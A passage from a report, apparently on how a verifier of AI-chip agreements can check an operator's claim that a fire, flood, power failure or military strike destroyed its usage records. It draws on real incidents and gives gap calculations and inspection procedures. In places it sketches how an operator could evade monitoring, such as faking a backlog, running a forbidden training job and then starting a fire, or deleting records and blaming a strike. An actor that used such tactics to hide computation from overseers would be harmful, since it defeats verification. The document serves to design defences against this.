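| Almere | Technical area | Power equipment | None reported | Temporary power took 114 hours instead of 72 |
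| Delhi | Lithium battery units | Racks and electrical equipment, number unknown | Unclear | A feared loss of 20 years of data, then recovery of most customers' data |

These fires became well known because they disrupted many people, so they probably did more damage than a typical data-center fire. They are therefore more useful for understanding how losses happen than for estimating how often they happen.

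All four fires began in or near power equipment. The pattern is similar in the Energy Incident Register, where UPS equipment or battery rooms were involved in more than half of the incidents for which the equipment at fault is known. A fire can also start among the servers, but a verifier should look more closely at a claim that one did.

What was lost depended largely on the walls and floors between the power equipment and the servers. In Almere, fire compartments kept most of the smoke out of the halls, while in Daejeon the batteries stood next to the servers. A floor plan from before the accident would therefore help a verifier judge whether a claimed loss is physically plausible. If an operator reports destroyed records on both sides of a two-hour fire wall, it should be able to explain how. Possible explanations include an open door or a storage system that spread each file across both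 rooms, as OVHcloud's archive may have done.

The length of an outage is a poor guide to how much data was lost. Fire had spread through all of SBG2 within 90 minutes of the first alarm, but the undamaged servers in SBG3 and SBG4 stayed off for more than a week. How long servers stay off depends largely on how quickly people can repair the power supply, clean off soot and get permission to enter. A verifier should ask about the condition of specific drives rather than accept a long shutdown as evidence of loss.

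Three of the four first accounts understated the number of customers affected, the cost or the repair time. In Delhi, the early fears about data loss appear to have been too pessimistic, at least for most customers. An honest operator may have to revise its account in either direction, so a revision alone is weak evidence of lying. More than three weeks after the fire, Tata announced that it had recovered most of the data, so a verifier who accepted a claim of total loss in the first two weeks could easily have been wrong.

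## Floods, power failures and military strikes

Floods and power failures usually destroy less stored data than fires do. A flood tends to stop a data center by ruining the pumps and electrical equipment in its basement, while the servers upstairs survive. A power cut erases data that a server has not yet saved and occasionally ruins a drive. Military strikes do the same kinds of damage as fires but can hit several data centers within a few days. In 2026, strikes caused permanent data losses in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Russia.

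### Water

On the evening of 29 October 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan with seawater. Data Center Knowledge's *After Sandy* (2012) reports that at 33 Whitehall Street, water filled two basement levels that held the fuel tanks and pumps for the backup generators of Datagram, a hosting company. Datagram said in a statement quoted by TechZone360 (2012) that the building had shut down "to avoid fire and permanent damage" because its electrical systems were underwater. HuffPost, whose own website went down, reported Datagram's claim that no customers had lost data. Datagram had not yet restored emergency power when it said this, so it probably had not tested every drive, but the claim is plausible because the water rose only a few feet into the lobby.

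The flood at 75 Broad Street destroyed the diesel pumps of another hosting company, Internap. In a notice quoted by Dice (2012), Internap estimated that it had fuel for five to seven hours. A third company, Peer 1, had its generator on the 17th floor of the same building. According to a timeline posted by its customer Squarespace, a website builder, and reproduced by the Green Data Center Blog (2012), water was entering the lobby by 8:30 p.m. and the basement had flooded badly by 10:30 p.m. At 8 a.m. the next morning, at most four hours of generator power remained. An operator there would have had about 15 hours between the first water and the expected loss of power, enough to send small records elsewhere if the network still worked.

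Staff from Peer 1 and its customers kept the power on by carrying fuel up 17 flights of stairs for three days. Squarespace, one of those customers, reported no downtime, but Availability Digest wrote that both Internap and Peer 1 had to shut down. A verifier who relied on such a summary could have accepted a claim of an outage at Peer 1 when at least one customer's servers had kept running.

Water from above is a greater danger to servers. On 25 April 2023, a cooling pipe leaked above a server room in Google's Paris region, and water also reached a UPS room, where it led to a fire. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2023), engineers learned of the leak after 45 minutes and decided about an hour later to switch off the cluster under it. Its last machines went off 2 hours 56 minutes after the leak began, by which time there was already smoke in the building. The cluster ran 58% of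 the virtual machines (software-defined servers rented to customers) in one of the region's zones, which are meant to fail separately from each other.

The fire took nearly 16 hours to put out. Water and greasy soot contaminated the cluster so badly that Google eventually scrapped it. Before that, its staff took the racks apart, cleaned and reassembled them, switched them on in stages, and recovered all the data. A verifier therefore can't treat a decision to scrap servers as evidence that their data was lost. The cleaning also removed much of the physical evidence, so a verifier who arrives late may need photographs of the racks taken before the cleaning.

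The Paris report also describes an honest mistake about where copies of a database were kept. The database coordinated the region's services and should have had one copy in each of three buildings, but two were in the building that lost power, so the outage spread to the whole region. An operator could make the same mistake about its usage records, so a verifier should check where the copies were.

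### Power and cooling failures

A server usually holds new data briefly in working memory before writing it to permanent storage. If the power fails before the write finishes, that data is lost. Batteries normally give the server time to finish, but they can run down. A surge or an abrupt loss of power can also damage the storage equipment and make older data unreadable.

In August 2015, lightning struck the power grid near Google's data center in Belgium four times in succession. Backup systems restored power quickly, but some recent data was on storage equipment prone to failure under repeated battery drain. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Persistent Disk issue in europe-west1-b* (2015), about 5% of the zone's standard disks had at least one read or write error over the following days. Only recent writes were permanently lost, amounting to less than 0.000001% of the disk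 space, or 10 megabytes per petabyte. Snapshots of the disks were unaffected. A failure like this could plausibly explain why an operator lost its last few seconds of records, but not why it lost records from three months earlier.

On 31 August 2019, mains power failed at 04:33 in one of the ten data centers that made up a zone in Virginia run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Generators started at once but began failing at around 06:00, which cut off 7.5% of the zone's virtual machines and storage volumes (virtual disks). Power returned at 07:45, and by 12:30 only 0.5% of the virtual machines were still impaired. The Register's *AWS celebrates Labor Day weekend by roasting customer data in US-East-1 BBQ* (2019) reproduces the AWS customer notices that give these details.

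The Register took this to mean that 99.5% of the affected systems had recovered. But an earlier AWS notice gave its percentages as shares of the whole zone. On that basis, the remaining 0.5% would be one in 15 of the machines that had lost power. AWS said only that a "small number" of volumes were unrecoverable, and never published the share of data lost for good. One customer lost a volume of more than a terabyte, including old data, and restored it from a snapshot about eight hours old. A power failure can therefore destroy old records, but it does this by ruining particular pieces of equipment, which the operator should be able to produce.

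A small fault can disrupt both power and cooling, as happened in July 2026 at a Dutch data center used by Google. The voltage dropped for three milliseconds, and breakers cut both mains feeds. One of the two backup power systems failed to take over, and an overload cut all power to one row of servers. The voltage drop also disabled the cooling system's controller, and construction work had made the backup unavailable. The temperature in the hall was 44°C about two hours after the fault (Google Cloud, 2026). Customers of three services had interruptions over a period of 14 hours 55 minutes.

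Google's report mentions no lost data. Staff shut down machines to protect customers' data from the heat, and all six storage clusters later passed their health checks. Stored data therefore seems unlikely to have been permanently lost, though the row that lost power abruptly would have lost any data held only in working memory. That could matter in the variant Baker and colleagues describe, where chips keep their certificates in working memory.

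A three-millisecond power dip stopped one operator's servers for 15 hours, with backup power and backup cooling both unavailable. A verifier might suspect that such an account was invented, but safeguards can fail together for ordinary reasons. This also happened in Sydney, where AWS reported that a storm cut mains power to several of its buildings and backup power did not work as designed in one of them.

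Honest operators also revise their explanations of power failures. Google first reported that lightning had hit its Belgian data center, then said it had hit the local grid instead, according to Data Center Knowledge. After an earlier power failure in Europe, AWS reported its utility's diagnosis that lightning had destroyed a transformer, and later said the utility no longer believed lightning was the cause.

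### Strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another exploded close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage equipment. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting in a statement quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

AWS has three zones in the UAE, and customers often keep copies in more than one of them to protect against a fire or power failure. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones at once, which defeated that protection. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally move their data to another country. An AI operator under similar rules might have a legitimate reason to keep every full copy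 of its records within range of the same attacker, although a treaty could still require it to send hashes abroad.

More strikes followed, and in April a second zone in the Bahrain region failed, which took the whole region offline. AWS told customers that restoring normal service in the UAE would take several months. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) reports that the threat of renewed attacks made it risky even to begin repairs.

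AWS, one of the world's largest cloud companies, did not announce the final losses until 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes. A verifier could not reasonably have expected a final inventory within a few weeks. AWS could not restore data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, so a zone knocked out by a drone may still hold recoverable data. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or from data that was still accessible, according to the AWS statement in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS gave no figure for the amount of data lost.

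### Strikes on Yandex

Yandex is a Russian technology company that runs a search engine, a cloud service and AI models. Drones hit its data center in Sasovo on 8 October 2026 and the one in Kaluga, which Yandex had called its most powerful, the next day, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). A third strike, on 11 October, stopped the Vladimir site completely, according to a Telegram channel cited in NV's *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026). Three of Yandex's six data centers were therefore hit in four days. A copy of Sasovo's records kept at Kaluga or Vladimir would have been in a separate failure domain but still at a site that was attacked.

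Yandex first said that several modules at its Kaluga data center were disabled and that the full damage was still unknown (Meduza, 2026, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*). Later in October it reported that it had recovered almost all of its cloud data (Ананьева, 2026, *"Яндекс" сообщил о потере 2,84% данных*). On 10 November it announced that 2.84% of customer data was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost no data.

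It is unclear what Yandex's 2.84% is a percentage of. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) treats it as a share of all customer data in Yandex's cloud and estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) treats it as a share of the data affected by the strikes. If the six sites held equal amounts of data, Meduza's reading would mean that the three damaged sites lost about 5.7% of their data, twice the share implied by The Moscow Times' reading. Yandex did not explain its calculation or say how many customers were affected, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026).

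Accounts also conflict about whether the strikes damaged the machines that would most interest an AI verifier. *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that train Yandex's language model. *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the supercomputers as damaged, but *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that they were not. Yandex then moved all three to a new location. If a monitoring agreement had covered them, the verifier would have had to trace the chips as well as their records.

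### Why war makes claims harder to check

Confirming that a strike took place is fairly easy. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the attacks on Amazon, and the Yandex strikes disrupted taxis, banks and email. Finding out which servers a strike destroyed is much harder. Inspectors may be unable to visit while more attacks are likely, as has happened to nuclear inspectors in war zones. Insurance policies commonly exclude war damage, so there may be no insurer's investigation to consult.

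War also gives operators a legitimate reason for secrecy. Showing a verifier the damaged halls or the new location of the chips could help an enemy choose its next target, so a refusal that would look suspicious in peacetime becomes reasonable. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* describes Yandex's new cloud zones as secret. A dishonest operator could give the same reason, and a verifier might not be able to tell the difference without an inspector whom both sides trusted to keep the location confidential.

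Operators and governments also have reasons to understate or exaggerate the damage. A company may play it down to reassure investors (Yandex's shares fell about 4% after the second strike), while an operator with records to hide would exaggerate it. If drones hit a site in March and again in April, an operator could also delete the surviving records in between and blame the loss on the second strike.

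### What to expect from each kind of event

| Event | Stored records lost | Warning before servers stop | Physical traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood from below | Few or none if the servers are above the water | Hours, usually after a storm forecast | Flooded basement, ruined pumps and electrical equipment |
| Leak from above | Few if staff switch off in time; otherwise possibly whole racks | Up to about three hours in Paris | Water and soot on the racks until cleaners remove them |
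| Power cut or surge | A tiny share, mostly recent writes, plus some whole volumes | None, or about 90 minutes if generators start and then fail | Failed drives and tripped breakers, otherwise little |
| Cooling failure | None reported in the 2026 Dutch case | About one to two hours | Temperature readings, but little visible damage |
| Military strike | From about 3% of customer data (Yandex) to everything held only in one region (Amazon in Bahrain) | Little or none for a single strike, though the danger may be known for days | Blast, fire and water damage |

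The ranges come from a handful of cases, most of them at large cloud companies that spread data over many machines and employ specialists to recover it. A small operator that keeps all its usage records on one storage system could really lose them all in a power cut that would make Google lose only a millionth of a percent of its data. The percentages are therefore most useful for judging claims about large sites. If a large operator says a power cut destroyed three months of records from thousands of servers, it should be able to show the verifier many failed drives.

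## How large a gap in the records a real disaster can leave

If an operator regularly copies its usage records to a place that a disaster at the data center would not affect, the disaster can destroy only the records made since the last copy. A verifier can therefore work out in advance how long a gap a real disaster could leave and compare it with the gap that the operator reports.

### The longest honest gap

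The calculation needs three durations:

longest honest gap = copying interval + transfer time + any backlog already reported before the event

Suppose an operator starts copying its records to another site every hour on the hour, and each copy takes ten minutes to arrive. The copy started at 2:00 holds everything up to 2:00, and the next one arrives at 3:10. If a fire destroys the servers at 3:09, the newest surviving copy is from 2:00, and 69 minutes of records are lost. A fire at 3:11 would destroy only 11 minutes of records. On this schedule, a real disaster leaves a gap of between 10 and 70 minutes, and 40 on average. A 65-minute gap would fit the schedule, but a three-month gap would need another explanation.

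A backlog is a set of copies not yet sent, for example because a network link has failed. If the operator reported a six-hour backlog before the fire, the limit rises by six hours. The operator must report it before the fire, because anyone can invent a backlog afterwards. Even then, an operator could fake a broken link, report the backlog, run a forbidden job and then start a fire. An agreement could limit this risk by making chips stop when the backlog reaches, say, a day. Shavit's design would stop them automatically, because it makes chips wait for an acknowledgement of each digest.

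The formula assumes that the chips stop when the disaster strikes, but on a large campus some may keep running. If the Strasbourg fire had cut the network link immediately, servers in the unburned buildings could have run for more than an hour without sending anything. A verifier should add this running time to the limit if power or alarm data confirm it.

A gap longer than the limit doesn't prove that the operator deleted anything. The copying software may have failed unnoticed, or the operator may never have made copies, as with the document store that burned in Daejeon. But the disaster then only partly explains the gap, and an agreement could penalize the operator for the missing copies without proof of deletion.

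### How much computation a gap could hide

If 10,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% utilization, together they perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. A one-hour gap in their records could therefore hide about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, and a 30-day gap about 1.0 × 10^25.

Whether that matters depends on the rule the verifier is enforcing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

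| Threshold | Gap needed with 10,000 chips | Gap needed with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty) | 2.9 days | 6.9 hours |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 (California's SB 53) | 289 days | 29 days |

A daily copy would thus be frequent enough for the smaller cluster under any of these rules, but the larger one could complete a run more than three times the draft treaty's limit between copies.

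Leading companies rarely publish the training computation of their newest models, so the most reliable comparisons are with older ones. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which would take the 10,000 chips about 110 days. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the same year, used 37 billion of its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which the same chips could do in under ten days. Three such runs could fit in a 30-day gap in the records. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to make verification harder.

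An operator that knew nobody was watching might exceed these figures by reaching higher utilization or by using less precise arithmetic, at which an H100 is about twice as fast. But a training run longer than the gap would have occupied the chips before or after it, so the operator would also have had to falsify records from outside the gap.

Short gaps also add up. About 70 one-hour gaps on the 10,000 chips would allow 10^24 operations, so a verifier should keep a running total of each operator's gaps. The total should include gaps across sites, because Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several groups of, for example, 5,000 chips carry out one large run together.

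### What counts as a separate failure domain

How far apart the copies need to be depends on the disasters they are meant to survive.

| Location of the second copy | What could still destroy both copies |
|---|---|
| Another room | A fire that spreads through the building, as in SBG2 |
| Another building on the campus | A flood, or a fire that spreads between buildings, as from SBG2 to SBG1 |
| Another campus in the region | An earthquake, or strikes like those that disabled two Amazon zones at once |
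| Another region of the country | A war, in which an attacker can choose targets far apart |
| Another country | A faulty or malicious command sent to both sites |
| The verifier's own store | An accident or security breach at the verifier |

For most accidents, a campus in another region is far enough away to keep a backup copy safe. BTW Media cites guidance from CNIL, the French data-protection authority, to keep at least one copy at a geographically separate site and one offline, and to test that the copies can be restored. The test matters because a remote copy can survive and still be unreadable, for example if the operator encrypted it and kept the only key in the building that burned.

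Distance between sites also doesn't stop an operator from deleting its own records, because an administrator who can log in to both sites can erase both copies in a few minutes. Only a copy held by someone else is protected from deliberate deletion by the operator. The verifier's store has this protection if it isn't in the operator's building.

### The OVHcloud backup lawsuits

Some of OVHcloud's customers found out only after the Strasbourg fire that their backups had been stored next to the originals. Their lawsuits show that a provider can promise separate copies and still store them together.

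France Bati Courtage runs a French franchise network of brokers for building work. It rented a virtual server from OVHcloud and paid extra for automatic backup. Under the contract, OVHcloud would make a backup every day, copy it three times and keep it in storage "physically isolated" from the server's infrastructure, but all the copies were in the same building as the server. On 3 April 2021, 24 days after the fire, OVHcloud told the customer that the copies had burned.

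OVHcloud argued in court that it had sold a "local backup", kept in the same data center. The commercial court in Lille rejected this argument in its *Jugement du 26 janvier 2023* (Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole, 2023). Neither the contract nor the sales documents used that term, and a 2017 guide that OVHcloud submitted recommended keeping at least one copy at an external site. The court also struck out a clause that excused OVHcloud from its duties after events such as fires, because a backup is useful only after such an event. It struck out a cap on damages as well, which OVHcloud put at €1,800.48.

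Bati Courtage asked for almost €6.5 million and won about €100,000, according to DCD's *OVHcloud ordered to pay €250k to two customers who lost data*. The court rejected the part of its claim that covered lost web addresses because it found no proof that the addresses had existed or that the fire had destroyed them. A verifier faces the same problem when an operator says that a fire destroyed records nobody else has seen.

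In April 2025 the court of appeal in Douai cut the award to €1,800.48, according to BTW Media. The judges agreed that OVHcloud had broken its contract by failing to preserve the backup for the customer to retrieve, and they rejected the fire as an excuse. But they upheld the cap on damages and did not find OVHcloud at fault for failing to use geographically separate sites. An oversight agreement that required only "isolated" copies could lead to the same dispute. Naming the permitted sites or setting a minimum distance between them would be safer.

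The software company Bluepad made its own backups rather than relying on OVHcloud's backup service. It rented a main server that was supposed to be in SBG1 and a backup server in SBG2. After the fire, it learned that both had been in SBG2. According to DCD's *A poor argument in court won't help your recovery from disaster*, OVHcloud's management console had shown the servers in separate buildings, and OVHcloud later admitted that the console was wrong. The Lille court noted that Bluepad could not have checked the location itself. It rejected OVHcloud's argument that the location was only an internal reference and awarded Bluepad €150,000 of the €330,000 it had claimed. OVHcloud said it would appeal, but no outcome appears to have been reported.

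Bluepad's data survived the fire. DCD reports that OVHcloud recovered the backup server and, without telling Bluepad, switched it on before returning it. An automatic script then erased what it treated as old data, and Bluepad received an empty server. A verifier could easily have mistaken this for evidence of deliberate deletion.

Customers who had bought no backup did worse in court. One of them, Adomos, had rented two servers, and in June 2022 the Lille court held that Adomos was responsible for backing up its own data.

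Unlike Bluepad, a verifier can insist on checking where the copies are. It could visit the second site before any disaster, pick some records at random and ask the operator to restore them there. If the operator has made an honest mistake like OVHcloud's, this test should reveal it while the originals still exist.

### What signed digests can prove

An operator may be unwilling to give the verifier its full records, but it can send digests at short intervals. A digest is typically 32 bytes long, however large the record. The chip signs each digest with a secret key, and the verifier uses the matching public key to confirm which chip signed it and that nobody has changed it since. If the chip also includes the previous digest when it calculates each new one, changing an old record would change every later digest, and the verifier would notice because it already holds the original digests.

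Suppose an operator reports that a fire in June destroyed its records for March, April and May. Hourly digests from those months would support its claim that the records existed. But if 2,000 chips sent no digests in April, the June fire can't be the reason. The operator might blame a network fault, but it should have reported the fault in April.

Digests also shorten the period the verifier knows nothing about. If the data center sends out full copies of its records once a day and digests once a minute, a fire might destroy a day of content, but the verifier would still have proof that records existed for all but the last minute or so. In one minute the 10,000 chips perform 2.4 × 10^20 operations, far too few for a large training run.

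However, digests can't replace the lost content. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check declared work by repeating part of it in a data center that both sides trust, but this check requires the original code and data, which may also have burned.

A digest doesn't show that a record was true either, since an operator can hash a false record as easily as a true one. If the operator's own software calculates the digest, the verifier learns only that the operator hasn't changed the record since hashing it. Records hashed by firmware on the chip are harder to falsify, but Baker and colleagues think that using chips' built-in features for verification still poses unsolved technical problems and that insecure chips may need replacing. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign any record. Network taps and power sensors could help show whether the records were accurate when the operator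 made them.

### Secrecy, bandwidth, cost and isolated sites

Operators have good reason to resist off-site copies, because full records can include a model's weights and training data, and a second copy gives thieves a second target. The operator can reduce this risk by encrypting the copy, storing it at another of its own sites and sending the verifier only digests. It would need to keep the encryption key at a third location.

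Digests can still reveal some information. If a record is short and predictable, such as one line in a billing ledger, the verifier could hash every plausible version until one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, but it would also need to copy those numbers off-site. Sending digests on a fixed schedule, whether or not the chips are busy, would also avoid revealing when the operator is training a model.

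Laws that keep data within a country don't necessarily prevent a company from keeping a backup at another site. As BTW Media points out, a rule that data must stay in France doesn't require the original and the backup to be in the same building. These laws are a bigger obstacle in a small country, as the strikes on Amazon's data centers showed.

Bandwidth rules out copying everything. If a cluster's internal traffic were a terabyte every ten seconds, it would be 80 times what a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry. Other records are much easier to send. The weights of a trillion-weight model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and would cross that connection in about 27 minutes. A digest with a signature, a time and a serial number might take up 128 bytes, so hourly digests from 10,000 chips would total 1.28 megabytes an hour. An agreement could therefore require digests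 every minute, job schedules every hour, weights once a day and only samples of the internal traffic. The verifier would then calculate a separate longest honest gap for each kind of record.

For a large operator, storage costs little compared with the chips. Keeping a daily two-terabyte copy for a year takes 730 terabytes, which would cost about $175,000 a year at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month. Ten thousand H100s cost roughly $310 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. A small operator might find staff and a second site harder to afford, but it could at least send digests, which need neither.

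Sites cut off from outside networks are the hardest case. A military data center may have no outside connection, and some safety measures would also restrict connections. For example, Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to sharply limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips, so that the group can't take part in a larger training run. This limit would also slow or prevent the copying of full records.

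Digests could still leave through a one-way link, which carries data out but not in. At 1.28 megabytes an hour, sending two terabytes of model weights disguised as digests would take about 178 years, which should ease any worry an operator might have about someone using the link to smuggle out a model.

If the operator can't accept even a one-way link, a courier could carry encrypted drives to another site. With daily collection and a four-hour trip, the longest gap a real disaster could leave is 28 hours. The 10,000 chips could perform 4 × 10^23 operations in that time, less than half the draft treaty's limit. With weekly collection, they could perform 2.5 × 10^24 operations in the longest gap, two and a half times the limit.

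## Securing the site, counting the hardware and finding the cause

The longest honest gap shows how many records a disaster could have destroyed, but a verifier has to examine the site to learn how many it did destroy. People start changing the site within minutes. Firefighters spray water, cleaners remove soot, and engineers move servers to other buildings to restore service. No oversight agreement for AI chips yet sets rules for this period, but verifiers can adapt procedures from ordinary accident investigations.

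### Immediate notice

An operator can usually give the time and place of an accident within hours, even if it doesn't yet know what it has lost. According to BEA-RI, the guard at OVHcloud's Strasbourg site received the alarm at 00:35 and reached the smoke-filled power room two minutes later. The staff had left the building by 00:39 and called the fire service at 00:42. An agreement could reasonably demand a first notice within, say, six hours. It would give the time the event began, the rooms affected, the clusters that had stopped and the time of the last copy sent off-site. (States already owe nuclear inspectors a special report after an accident that may have cost them material.)

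An early notice commits the operator to a basic account of the event before it knows what the verifier can check. If the operator reports a fire in hall 3 on the first day and adds hall 5's records to the losses in the third week, it should be able to explain what it learned in between. Revisions can have good reasons, as OVHcloud's did, so the verifier should keep every dated version and ask why each change was made. If the chips send digests every minute, the verifier can also compare the order in which they stopped with the reported path of the fire.

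The notice should also suspend automatic deletion at the operator's other sites. Baker and colleagues suggest letting operators discard sensitive data after a few days. Under such a rule, the copies that could confirm or refute the claim might be deleted in the first week of the inquiry.

### Freezing the site

A freeze bans clearing, repairing or throwing away anything until someone has recorded it. It can begin only when the site is safe, which may take days. In Strasbourg, BEA-RI's investigators could not enter SBG2 the day after the fire. Dismantling its steel frame later required particular care, partly because court experts still had to examine the areas where they thought the fire had started.

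After the Daejeon fire, firefighters moved all the batteries from the server room into water tanks, according to Batteries News' *Police probe lithium-ion batteries, conflicting accounts in Daejeon data center fire*. This was the right decision because charged batteries can explode after a fire, but it separated the most important evidence from its surroundings. A freeze therefore needs an exception for safety work, and anyone who moves an object should first photograph it and number its position.

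Pressure to restore services is harder to manage. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection found that 12 of the 58 systems at Daejeon with the highest recovery priority took more than three weeks to restore. The center had started with the most damaged computer rooms, which a verifier would most want left untouched.

Freezing the whole site would also be expensive. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million. Releasing rooms one at a time would reduce that cost. Undamaged halls could return to service after a quick count, while burned ones stayed closed longer. The agreement should also set a deadline for the inspectors to arrive. If they miss it, the operator could start work after photographing everything, and it would be unfair to blame the operator later for disturbing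 the scene.

### Keeping surviving drives safe

DCD's *OVHcloud ordered to pay €250,000 to two customers who lost data* describes only one server that OVHcloud wiped before returning it after the Strasbourg fire, Bluepad's backup machine. But a report spread that the company had "wiped servers before returning them," which suggests that it deliberately erased several. That phrase appears in the article's summary, which StorageNewsletter's *OVHcloud to Pay €250,000 to Two Customers* reproduced.

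The judgment supports the narrower version. According to the extracts in Université de Montpellier's *Journée d'actualisation de droit de l'internet* (2024), OVHcloud told Bluepad that the server had burned, but restarting it about a month later triggered purge scripts that emptied it. The judges held that OVHcloud should at least have warned Bluepad or let it restart the machine itself. They faulted the company for taking no precautions, not for destroying anything on purpose.

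A technician who turns on a server only to see whether it still works can destroy the records on it, because purge scripts often delete data by age. If a script deletes backups more than 14 days old and the server has been off for a month, every backup on it is past the limit when the power returns. Something like this would explain why Bluepad's server came back empty.

For that reason, nobody should switch on a surviving server to find out what it holds. A technician can remove the drives, connect each one through a device that blocks writing, and copy it in full. Both sides keep a hash of the copy, and all later recovery work uses the copy. None of this requires the verifier to read the data. The drives can stay encrypted in a locked room at the operator's site, under seals from both sides, with a log of everyone who handles them.

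The log matters because operators sometimes move hardware for innocent reasons. Sharma reports in *OVH has had to can a second data centre following fire* that when OVHcloud gave up on SBG1, it decided to move the undamaged servers to SBG4. Without a list of serial numbers and rack positions from before and after such a move, nobody could later tell which servers had stood near the fire.

The building's own data needs the same protection. BEA-RI asked OVHcloud for the voltages, currents and operating mode of the UPS units at the moment of failure, but the company said it didn't have them. The batteries had no monitoring system. An agreement could require operators to send such readings off-site, along with alarm, camera and door-access data. They take up little space and reveal almost nothing about an AI model.

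### Counting the chips

The count starts from the last inventory that the operator declared before the accident, corrected for deliveries and removals since then:

unaccounted chips = declared − (intact + damaged + burned)

Suppose an operator had declared 10,000 H100 chips, and inspectors find 6,200 intact, 1,100 damaged and 2,650 burned. That leaves 50 unaccounted for. Some may be away for repair or buried under a collapsed floor. But 50 H100s are more than three times the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

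The longer chips stay missing, the more computation they could perform. At 40% utilization, about 320 missing H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 90 days, about 80 could reach it in a year, and 50 could reach it in roughly 19 months. The verifier can use figures like these to decide how long to keep looking.

Burned chips are the hardest to count because fire destroys labels and circuit boards. But silicon melts at about 1,400°C, hotter than most building fires, so many of the chips should still be in the debris, although falling metal may have crushed them. An H100's processor is one large piece of silicon, so inspectors can open a burned server and check whether it ever held accelerators. This would expose an empty replica like those in the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme, but not a server filled with cheap or broken chips.

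Inspectors needn't open every server. If 50 of the 2,650 burned chips are missing from their servers, and inspectors look for 150 of the 2,650, chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Replicas would probably stand together in a few racks, so inspectors should spread the sample over the whole burned area, not just the racks that are easiest to reach.

Drives should be counted separately because they hold the usage records. An operator that kept its storage elsewhere could lose every accelerator in a hall without losing any records. Published damage figures seldom include a drive count. OVHcloud listed servers, and the Daejeon center listed "systems".

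### Comparing the damage with the missing records

After counting the hardware, the verifier can map how badly each room was damaged and, separately, where the missing records were stored, which may be far from the chips they describe. A hall's records can survive a fire in the hall, or be lost in a storage-room fire next door that leaves the hall undamaged.

| What the maps show | Innocent explanation to test | What would count against the operator |
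|---|---|---|
| Records are missing from a room the fire never reached | Files split across several rooms, a drive ruined by the power cut, or a purge script that ran at restart | The drives work, other files on them are intact, and deletions took place after the fire |
| One customer's or one month's records are missing, while others on the same drives survive | The storage system kept those records on separate drives that burned | The system's own index places the missing files on surviving drives |
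| Off-site copies exist for the weeks before and after the gap | A failed network link that the operator reported at the time | No reported fault, and other copies went out normally that week |
| Far more records are missing than the burned drives could hold | Heavy compression, or an inventory that was out of date | Purchase and maintenance papers confirm the smaller number of drives |

Missing records deserve the most attention when their content is related. A fire destroys whatever is on the drives it reaches, regardless of customer or date, while a person deleting records would choose them by content. If the missing files all concern one training run and the files stored beside them are readable, the fire is a poor explanation.

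However, many storage systems move older data to separate, cheaper machines, so a fire in one room could destroy everything from before a certain date and nothing after it. OVHcloud's entire archive was unreadable although only 32% of it was in the building that burned. The operator should therefore describe its storage layout to the verifier before learning which mismatches the verifier has found, and ideally before any accident.

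Deletion times can settle many of these cases. Drives often keep traces of when files were deleted, and the verifier can compare these with the door-access log to see who was in the room. An administrator could have logged in remotely or changed the server's clock, so network records from outside the site are a useful check on both.

### How investigators look for a cause

In a cause-and-origin investigation, investigators first work out where the fire began, using burn patterns, witnesses, cameras and the order in which alarms went off. They then search that area for a heat source that could have started the fire and the material it could have ignited. Finally, they ask what brought the two together, such as a fault, a mistake or a deliberate act.

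Each kind of evidence can mislead. BEA-RI warned that the smoke detectors in SBG2 showed where smoke went, not where the flames were, and that different types of detector react at different speeds. Investigators treated burn marks on a floor as a sign of arson until experiments showed that a fire that fills a room can leave similar marks by itself.

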